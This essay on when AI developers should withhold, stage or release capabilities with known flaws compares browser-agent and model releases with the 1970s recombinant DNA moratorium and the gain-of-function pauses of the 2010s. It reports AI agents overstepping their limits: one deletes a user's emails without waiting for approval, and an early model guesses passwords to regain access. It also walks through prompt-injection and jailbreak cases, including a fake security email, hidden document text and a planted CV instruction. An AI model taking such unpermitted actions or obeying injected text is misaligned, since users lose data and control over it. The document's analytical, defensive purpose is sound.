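# When to withhold an AI capability until a known vulnerability is solved

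## The choice between withholding, staging and releasing with a known flaw

AI developers usually know of some flaws in a product before release. They fix the ones they can and accept the trivial ones. The decision is harder when a useful new capability has a flaw that can do real damage and that nobody yet knows how to remove. The developer must then withhold the capability, release it to a few people first, or release it widely with the flaw. Molecular biologists faced a version of this choice in the 1970s, when they learned to splice genes, as did virologists in the 2010s. AI developers have faced it since at least 2019.

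Suppose a company is ready to sell an AI agent it has built, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, email or code, as well as answering in text. This agent can read its owner's email and browse the web. The company knows that a hostile web page can sometimes make the agent work for whoever wrote the page.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in roughly this position in August 2025. It had built a browser extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms on a user's behalf. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) describes 123 test cases in which Anthropic's staff tried to hijack the extension. Without defences, 23.6% of the attacks worked. In one successful attack, the testers posed as an employer's security team and emailed a request for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first. New defences cut the success rate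 to 11.2%. Anthropic gave the extension to 1,000 subscribers and held back the general release.

Within two months, a competitor that knew of the same flaw went further. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers soon manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. OpenAI had expected such attacks. Atlas included a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user alert while the agent is on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025).

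### Three kinds of flaw

In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads text, such as a web page, and takes it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that asks a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system. The attack also takes little effort to repeat. Anthropic points out in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that a single planted page can compromise any agent that reads it.

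In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who prompts a model in a way that gets past its safeguards. These safeguards often include safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those that look harmful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon prompted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to show how one could be exploited. Most jailbreaks unblock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

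An agent can do something nobody asked for or permitted even when there is no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without waiting, more than 200 of them according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue's account, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she explained that the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", the step in which its software condenses a long session to make room for more.

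It matters who a flaw could hurt. Prompt injection and unauthorized actions first harm the person using the agent, who can at least weigh the risk. Anthropic advised its 1,000 testers to keep the extension away from financial, legal and medical sites. A jailbroken model mostly endangers strangers, such as a power company's customers, who haven't agreed to the risk that someone will use a chatbot to attack the grid. That may be why the US government stepped in against Fable 5 over a jailbreak rather than a hijacked browser.

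### Solved or mitigated

A flaw is solved when nobody can exploit it or, for unauthorized actions, when the agent can no longer take them. It is mitigated when exploits become rarer, harder or less harmful. Developers and journalists often confuse the two, and a decision to release can depend on whether a flaw is solved or only mitigated.

SQL injection is an older flaw that has a reliable fix. Many websites keep their data in databases that use a language called SQL, and in the 1990s attackers discovered that they could type SQL commands into an ordinary form field and the database would run them. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine cannot run the text as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix, because a language model takes in its instructions and a stranger's email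 as one stream of text. Without one, developers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C adds, it may be the wrong place for a language model.

Mitigation can still work well enough that people start to call the problem solved. In July 2026 Anthropic's testers attacked Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and none succeeded with the strongest safeguards switched on. The Decoder's headline was *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article explained that the result depended on the added safeguards and that 3.7% of attempts succeeded without them. The system card that reports these results also covers coding, where attackers with 200 attempts per scenario still succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios with safeguards on.

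Even a score of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent meets on the web, an agent with a true failure rate of about 2.3% of scenarios would get a perfect score one time in twenty. The sample is not random, because attackers invent new methods once the old ones fail. In another respect the test was harsher than real use, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they are targeting. A zero on one test also doesn't guarantee a zero on another. In August 2025, Anthropic's defences had already stopped every attack in a small set of browser-specific tricks while letting through about one in nine on the main test.

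Mitigations also have drawbacks. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often.

### What a developer or a government can stop

A technology can be held back at several stages. Scientists can stop a kind of experiment, as molecular biologists did in 1974 with some work on recombinant DNA. A funder can stop paying for research, as the US government did in 2014 with certain studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. An AI company can halt training, the computation that produces a model. It can finish the model and bar its own staff from using it, or let staff use it but keep it from customers. It can also release a product with one function missing, as Anthropic did when it ran its browser pilot but blocked Claude from financial services sites.

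Withholding, staging and releasing with a known flaw each leave a different risk in place. A model withheld from customers may still be in use inside the company. During an internal evaluation, an early version of Claude Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Delaying the public release would not have prevented this.

Withholding means not releasing a capability at all for the time being. A staged release gives it to few users, or with limited functions, and widens access as evidence comes in. Anthropic's Chrome extension is a fairly clear example of staging. In 2025 Anthropic said it wanted an attack success rate "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but gave no figure. It opened the extension to everyone on its Max subscription plan when it launched the model Claude Opus 4.5. On a newer and tougher test, the original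 safeguards with the older model Claude Sonnet 4 had let through 10.7% of attacks, and the new combination of model and safeguards let through 1.4%. The company wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk. Without a threshold fixed beforehand, an outsider could not have told whether 1.4% met Anthropic's standard or whether the standard was set to fit the result.

Stages can also divide people by how far the developer trusts them, and a staged release need not end with everyone getting the same access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the release of one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Everyone could use Fable 5, which hands requests on some risky subjects to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. The split was still in place in November, when Anthropic invited organizations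 in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A pause stops research, funding, training or access that was already under way. A recall is a pause in which the developer withdraws a product customers already have, temporarily or permanently. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government put export controls on both models that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations after the government approved this on June 26, and Fable 5 to the public on July 1. A developer can recall a model this quickly only when customers use it over the internet, because it cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded.

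### Why the choice is hard

Delaying a release also delays its benefits. Anthropic's own staff had found the browser agent useful for calendars and expense reports, but those uses were hardly urgent. The stakes were higher with the Mythos models, which, by Anthropic's account, had helped defenders secure critically important software. Delaying those models by weeks could leave a vulnerability unpatched for weeks. Anthropic was describing its own products, so its claims deserve some discount, but the benefits are real.

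eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* noted that Perplexity, Google and Microsoft all had competing browser agents when the Chrome pilot began. The argument that "someone else will ship it anyway" is strongest for jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one capable model. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 rested partly on the fact that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had extracted. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks makes this comparison a formal rule. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that uncovered Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have rated as severe when the flaw became public in December 2021, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. The reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company applies it in turn, each release lowers the measured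 danger of the next.

The argument that rivals will release the capability anyway is weaker for prompt injection. If an attack deletes a user's inbox, the victim is the developer's own customer, and a rival's equally vulnerable product does not reduce that loss. Rivals matter here only if customers who cannot get one agent switch to another with worse defences, which is plausible but needs to be shown in each case.

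Some flaws may never go away. OpenAI, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If such a flaw is never solved, a developer that withholds a capability until it is will never release it. Some critics would accept that. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post on his weblog, *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), repeated his expectation that the idea of an agentic browser extension "is fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), held that no agentic system was secure against prompt injection and that most developers were pretending the problem did not exist.

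Attacks succeed much less often in tests than they did then, which answers part of the complaint. But Willison and Schneier were asking for a guarantee, and the developers are offering a low rate of successful attacks. People accept a low rate elsewhere, as with email fraud. Whether they should accept one here depends on how many attacks an agent meets and how much harm each successful one does.

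Last, some flaws appear only in use. Anthropic ran its pilot partly because, it said, internal testing cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the forms malicious content takes. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox but failed when she connected it to her larger, real one. Her case also shows the limit of staging, because a trial reveals only the failures that occur under its conditions, and her test inbox was too small to trigger this failure.

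Laboratories can also find more than this argument suggests. OpenAI trained an AI system by trial and error to write prompt injections, and it came up with strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. One of its planted emails led the Atlas agent, which was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI found that attack itself, but after Atlas was on the market. A developer that claims it can learn something only by releasing should have to describe what it tried first.

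### Four questions for each episode

Gene splicing, flu viruses and browser agents have little in common technically. Four questions make the decisions about them comparable:

1. Who decided? It may have been the researchers or developers themselves, a funder, or a government, and a decision can pass from one to another midway.
2. What was stopped? A halt to a few experiments and a halt to a whole field can both go by the name "moratorium".
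3. What ended it? The answer is the ending condition: whatever someone had to show, build or adopt before work or access resumed. Sometimes nobody had stated one.
4. Was the flaw solved by then, or mitigated, or neither?

Anthropic decided on its own how to stage the release of its Chrome extension. It held back general release and, within the pilot, blocked access to a few categories of website. It moved to the next stage once it had better safeguards and a lower attack rate, but it published no threshold for that decision. Anthropic mitigated the flaw and disclosed this.

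## The recombinant DNA moratorium and how its rules were relaxed, 1971 to the early 1980s

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. To get enough of it to study, biologists clone it by putting it into bacteria, which copy it each time they divide. In the early 1970s biologists mostly used *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which they had studied extensively. Strains of *E. coli* also live in the human gut, so a bacterium carrying a harmful gene might leave the laboratory inside the person who made it.

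### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to learn how a monkey virus called SV40 causes tumours in laboratory animals. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, by the historian Doogab Yi (2025), reconstructs the experiment that Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz began preparing in December 1970. Mertz planned to join SV40's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy alongside their own chromosome. She would then grow the hybrid in *E. coli* and return the copied viral genes to mammalian cells to see what they did.

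Mertz described the plan in the summer of 1971 at a course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the experiment could create bacteria that spread a cancer-causing gene through the population, and he urged Berg to stop. Berg at first saw no real danger and thought the work might help cancer patients. Mertz, who had not seriously considered the hazard before, told Berg she would not go on. That winter, after consulting the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Berg suspended the work.

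His laboratory had made the hybrid molecule by then. *Biochemical Method for Inserting New Genetic Information into DNA* (Jackson, Symons and Berg, 1972) described how. Nobody in the laboratory put the molecule into a living cell. Mertz made more of it in June 1972 by a much easier method, then destroyed it in a steam sterilizer.

The hazard was a conjecture, since nobody had seen a hybrid bacterium cause cancer. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had seen their browser agent delete a user's emails. The little evidence about the hazard was mixed. In 1973 Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had some, so the virus was already getting past ordinary laboratory precautions, but none reported an illness. The biochemist Maxine Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, noted that millions of people had received SV40 in contaminated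 polio vaccines in the 1950s with no sign of related harm.

Other researchers went ahead with cloning despite Berg's restraint. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned DNA they had joined from two bacterial plasmids. By October they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had cloned a frog gene. The frog experiment ended the lead held by Berg's group, and Berg learned of it only once it was finished. His decision still had some influence on which DNA they used. They left the tumour virus alone, and Morrow, who had watched Mertz give up her project, considered a frog gene much less likely to raise safety objections.

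### The Berg letter

Boyer announced the plasmid results in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. The method was simple, and some attendees began to worry about what others would do with it. A majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote to the Academy's president that certain hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem, and the Academy chose Berg to lead it.

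Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The result was an open letter, which biologists soon called the Berg letter. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published it in *Science* on July 26. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

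- **Type 1:** giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already carry, or building plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. Mertz's experiment belonged here.

They warned that cloning ordinary animal genes "should not be undertaken lightly", because animal DNA often contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop. An experiment like Morrow's could therefore continue. The pause covered only part of the field, though people remember it as a moratorium on recombinant DNA.

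The signatories wanted the moratorium to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. To that end, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they had little data, that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

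Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed. It was probably easier to accept because the signatories included leading researchers whose own work it would restrict, the request covered few experiments, and the planned meeting meant that nobody was agreeing to wait indefinitely.

### What Asilomar decided

The meeting took place on February 24–27, 1975, at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) records 155 participants, 83 from US institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organizers mostly invited people who did this research or were considering it, along with some experts on its hazards.

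On the last day, the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could proceed under safeguards. Katja Grace's case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), reports that Watson, Cohen and Lederberg voted against the organizers' document.

The central principle was that containment should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels. Minimal-risk experiments needed only the habits of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench. High-risk experiments needed air locks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out. Because the organizers expected estimates of risk to be "difficult and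 intuitive at first", they wanted stricter protection at the beginning, to be adjusted as knowledge improved.

The participants' other main idea was biological containment, a second barrier within the organism itself in case someone made a mistake and the air locks or safety cabinets failed. Biologists would breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and pair them with plasmids that could not spread to other bacteria. If someone carried a few bacteria home on a sleeve, they should die out and take the foreign gene with them. The organizers insisted that researchers test these weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

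Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. But researchers could now do Mertz's experiment, which had been deferred, if they used a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host.

The moratorium lasted seven months and ended because scientists had agreed on rules for resuming work, though they still knew very little about the hazard. Berg and colleagues wrote that nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals or people. Little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them.

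The participants had met only the second of the Berg letter's conditions, containment, and only in part, because the weakened bacteria were still under development. They did not know how large the hazard was. Using containment was still defensible, since the barriers would reduce the danger whether it was large or small, but the participants could not tell whether the barriers were far too strong or not strong enough.

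### The 1976 guidelines and one experiment under them

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 history by NIH official Bernard Talbot. The committee spent most of the year turning the Asilomar principles into detailed rules. The National Institutes of Health (1976) released the final guidelines on June 23, 1976, and applied them to its own laboratories and the researchers it funded.

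NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a Federal Register notice, that its guidelines set stricter conditions for research than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned every other one a physical containment level, from P1 to P4. Experiments in *E. coli* also received a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. All three used K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human bowel.

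| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | P1, plus safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | P2, plus special equipment and lower air pressure, so that air flows into the laboratory |
| P4 | An isolated facility where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or bacterial viruses |
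| EK2 | A genetically weakened system that laboratory tests show can rarely keep the foreign DNA alive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including primates or humans |

Suppose Mertz had applied to do her original experiment in January 1977. Singer set out the rules in enough detail to follow it through.

1. **Is it banned?** The guidelines prohibited cloning DNA from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk. The institute rated SV40 as low risk, so the experiment was allowed.
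2. **What kind of DNA is it?** It came from an animal virus. The rules required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.
3. **Which combination is available?** NIH had not yet certified any EK3 system. That left P4 with EK2, and few institutions had a P4 laboratory.
4. **Which host and plasmid can she use?** The plasmid she had prepared in 1971 was not on the certified list. She would have needed a weakened strain called χ1776 with one of two approved plasmids, or an approved bacterial virus.
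5. **Can she move to an easier level later?** Once she had cloned a piece of the virus and shown that it contained no harmful genes, she could continue at P3 with EK2. The tumour-causing genes, which interested her most, would presumably have failed that test.

SV40, a live virus that could infect people, required only conditions equivalent to P2. A researcher therefore needed a much more secure laboratory to put its DNA into a crippled bacterium than to grow the virus. The argument for the difference was that *E. coli* might carry viral genes to places the virus could not reach, but nobody had tested whether it would. The comparison shows how much of the rulebook rested on conjecture. The Asilomar statement would have let Mertz work in a moderate-risk laboratory, which resembled P3.

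The certification of χ1776 also fulfilled part of the Asilomar bargain. For researchers in Mertz's position, the moratorium ended in practice when someone had built a suitable host and NIH had accepted the test results, nearly two years after the Asilomar vote.

### Why the rules were later relaxed

Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH's director when it issued the guidelines, says in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revision within six months. He thought the molecular biologists who wrote them should have consulted more widely, especially with specialists in infectious disease, who had a better sense of how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen.

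NIH brought such specialists together in June 1977 for a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen (Talbot). They reached this judgment by pooling old and new findings, and the old ones could have informed the rules from the start. The workshop dealt only with K-12, so NIH held further meetings on viruses and plant pathogens before it revised the rules for those.

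Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested the danger directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice readily but does not appear to infect people. In a P4 laboratory, they and their colleagues put the complete polyoma genome into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then looked for antibodies to polyoma as a sign of infection. They deliberately made infection more likely by using a susceptible animal and a large dose of bacteria carrying the whole viral genome.

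The experiment was one of the few that could measure the safety of recombinant DNA. It started late, partly because opponents sued in May 1977 to block it on safety grounds, and a federal court did not rule for the government until March 1978 (Fredrickson).

Rowe, Martin, Mark Israel and Hardy Chan published the results in *Science* in March 1979. The bacteria with polyoma DNA in a plasmid infected none of the mice, whether the mice swallowed them or were injected with them. In a second set of tests, the researchers used a virus that infects bacteria to carry the DNA. When this virus held two joined copies of the polyoma genome, injections infected some mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

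So the feared route of infection was possible, but the hybrids were much less dangerous than the virus they came from, which weakened the case for guarding them more closely than the virus itself. The tests covered only one virus in one animal, and they could not rule out a slow harm such as a rare cancer in people decades later. They were still better evidence than anything available at Asilomar.

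The Falmouth meeting contributed to NIH's first major relaxation of the rules, which took effect on January 2, 1979. The polyoma papers appeared two months later, so the published results could only support later decisions.

Another reason came from recombinant DNA research itself. In the late 1970s biologists discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain stretches that a cell must cut out of the gene's message before using that message. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a natural human gene was unlikely to work in *E. coli* by accident. Yi lists this among the findings NIH considered when it relaxed its rules.

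Experience also suggested that the risk was low. Talbot wrote that by 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories over more than ten years, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. In the early years, good containment could partly explain this record. It became stronger evidence that the organisms were harmless as NIH relaxed containment requirements and accidents still did not occur.

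The evidence from Falmouth took 18 months to affect the binding rules. NIH had always intended to update the rules but had included no procedure in them for doing so. It published a draft revision in September 1977, held a hearing in December, published another draft in July 1978 and held another hearing in September. Meanwhile, researchers worked under rules that NIH's advisers considered too strict.

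The 1978 revision finally created a procedure. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH would publish at least 30 days before the advisory committee debated it in public, and an NIH official would then decide. Talbot counted a revision about every three months from then on. Judith Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, dated the main steps:

- **January 1980:** NIH lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. Many researchers using it now had to notify only a local safety committee.
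- **November 1980:** It lowered physical containment requirements again, this time for additional host cells.
- **July 1981:** It exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines.
- **April 1982:** It adopted a simpler version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organizers, and a colleague proposed making the rules a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

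By then, biologists had concluded that most experiments with K-12 had never posed a serious danger. Nobody had solved the flaw in the sense of removing a danger. The barriers they built in 1975 gave them time to find this out, but also meant several years of restrictions that, in hindsight, were mostly unnecessary. The finding did not extend to everything on the original lists, and in 1982 the committee still wanted prior review for certain experiments.

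### Who decided, and who was left out

Scientists who worked with recombinant DNA called the moratorium, chose most of those who could attend the Asilomar conference and drafted its conclusions. NIH's advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. They included David Hogness, who had signed the Berg letter, and Rowe, who later ran the polyoma tests.

Fredrickson, who had become NIH's director in 1975, decided that this was too narrow a base for public rules. When the committee finished its draft in December, its chairman telephoned him. The chairman came back with his shoulders drooping and told his colleagues that Fredrickson wanted a public hearing. Many of them resented the decision.

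At the hearing, in February 1976, critics objected that the scientists writing the rules had an interest in the outcome. One critic, Roy Curtiss, was himself a member of the committee and suggested that NIH consult a broader group (Yi). NIH added some administrative structure but kept most of the scientists' recommendations. It also gave non-scientists more places on the committee. It added two in 1976, and the 1978 revision expanded the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

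Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took part more directly. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard University and MIT, which are both in the city, and appointed a board of citizens to study the question. The members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a physician and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started (Talbot).

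The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February. Several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland later made the guidelines mandatory too.

Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of the research, with different rules in every town, and he had reason to worry about the delays that could cause. But the Cambridge case is weak evidence that the public would have banned the work. People there with no stake in the research reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, in about the time the original moratorium had lasted. Their involvement also gave the outcome a legitimacy that a vote of invited researchers could not have given it.

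### The narrow agenda

Critics have also objected to the questions that Asilomar left out. Yi, drawing on earlier historians, describes how Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military use. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz, but did not. Signer wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research. He belonged to a group that believed scientists alone should not decide who would benefit from the technology and who would bear its risks.

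Baltimore's reason was that questions of values and politics could obscure the technical discussion of biohazards. This was sensible for a meeting of three and a half days. The participants had to decide whether and how to resume certain experiments, and they might well have failed to do so if they had also tried to settle the future of human genetics. The organizers did include a session on legal and ethical concerns.

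The reply is less convincing about who should decide, because decisions about containment also depend on values. Scientists can estimate the chance that a bacterium will escape, but that estimate doesn't settle how large a chance the neighbours should have to accept. At an earlier meeting on laboratory hazards, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale University had argued that even the deaths of five or ten people might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. He may have been right, but a virologist has no special authority to make that trade-off for others.

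Mertz had reached a similar conclusion when she abandoned her project. She thought it was "for society to decide" whether a discovery was to its benefit. The excluded subjects still drew protest in March 1977, when demonstrators concerned about the ethics of genetic engineering and its control by private companies disrupted a forum at the National Academy of Sciences.

### A patent and voluntary compliance

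Commercial interests were involved well before Asilomar. Cohen submitted an account of the cloning method to Stanford's technology licensing office in June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared with his and Boyer's names on it. Stanford filed for a patent in November, during the moratorium, because a legal deadline was about to pass.

Stanford's patent application did not break the moratorium, since it covered methods that Cohen and Boyer had already published and the Berg letter did not mention patents. But it put the university in an awkward position. Two weeks before Asilomar, one of its officials noted that Stanford was seeking rights to the technique while its scientists were telling everyone else to "go slow". Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, but most of the researchers at Asilomar did not know about it (Yi).

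Disclosure would have been better, because participants were about to decide how freely people could use a technology and had reason to want to know who might profit from it. But there is no sign that the patent changed the outcome, and Cohen voted against the organizers' document.

Stanford later argued that the patent could improve safety, since Stanford could require companies that licensed the method to follow the NIH guidelines. The guidelines did not otherwise bind private companies, so this might have worked in principle. But the head of Stanford's licensing effort had already conceded that the main safeguard was responsible conduct by scientists, and Yi finds little evidence that the patent effectively controlled how anyone used the technology.

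Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and several groups were soon racing to clone the gene for human insulin. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for work with natural human DNA. Boyer did not want to work in one, so Genentech commissioned chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. The rules were meant to contain unknown genes that might come along with natural DNA, and a synthetic gene contained none. Genentech had therefore avoided the restriction by removing the hazard that justified it, which is about the best result a safety rule can have. Its scientists produced insulin in bacteria in September 1978.

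One of its competitors, a laboratory at UCSF, broke the rules in early 1977 when a researcher, apparently by mistake, cloned rat insulin DNA in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on February 4 but continued to work with the clones for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF reported that, among the young scientists, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

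Congress considered applying the same rules to public and private research. Legislators introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, by Talbot's count. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none reached the floor of either chamber. In January 1980 NIH instead added a section on voluntary compliance to its guidelines. Companies could register their safety committees and ask NIH to review their plans, and NIH would protect their trade secrets.

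By 1983, 51 companies had registered. Some asked permission to exceed the 10-litre limit to manufacture products such as insulin and growth hormone, and NIH approved their requests after review. The companies had reasons beyond public spirit to cooperate, since a visible refusal could have revived the bills in Congress. Registration is only modest evidence of safe conduct, because NIH checked that a company's committee had the right kind of members, which revealed little about what its scientists did in the laboratory.

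## The gain-of-function pauses, 2011 to 2017, and the rules that followed

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Some of it is routine, as when vaccine makers adapt flu strains to grow well in eggs. The disputes of the 2010s concerned a much smaller set of experiments, in which virologists made dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The virologists of 2011 were working with a virus that had already killed people, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had not known whether their hybrid bacteria could harm anyone. The virologists and their critics argued about how likely the virus was to escape and how much the experiments would help in a future pandemic.

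### Bird flu in ferrets

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had infected only a few people, probably through direct contact with infected birds, but more than half of those people had died. The virus did not pass from person to person, but scientists and health officials worried that it might mutate into a form that did (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

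In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his group had created a strain of H5N1 that could spread between ferrets, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, had reached a similar result, and in both cases the virus travelled through the air. Flu researchers commonly use ferrets as stand-ins for people, so the experiments suggested, but did not prove, that H5N1 could cause a human pandemic. The US government had funded both groups, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

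Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both. Its 25 voting members came from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. The board had no legal power over the journals. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after its researchers had submitted them for publication.

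The board recommended publishing the papers without the details that someone could misuse. On December 20 the government asked both journals to print only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). Authorized researchers would still get the full versions.

This compromise lasted about three months. In March 2012 the board recommended publishing both papers in full. It was judging revised versions, so it had not simply changed its mind about the same evidence. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper, but 6 of the 18 members voting still opposed full publication of Fouchier's.

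### The researchers' own pause

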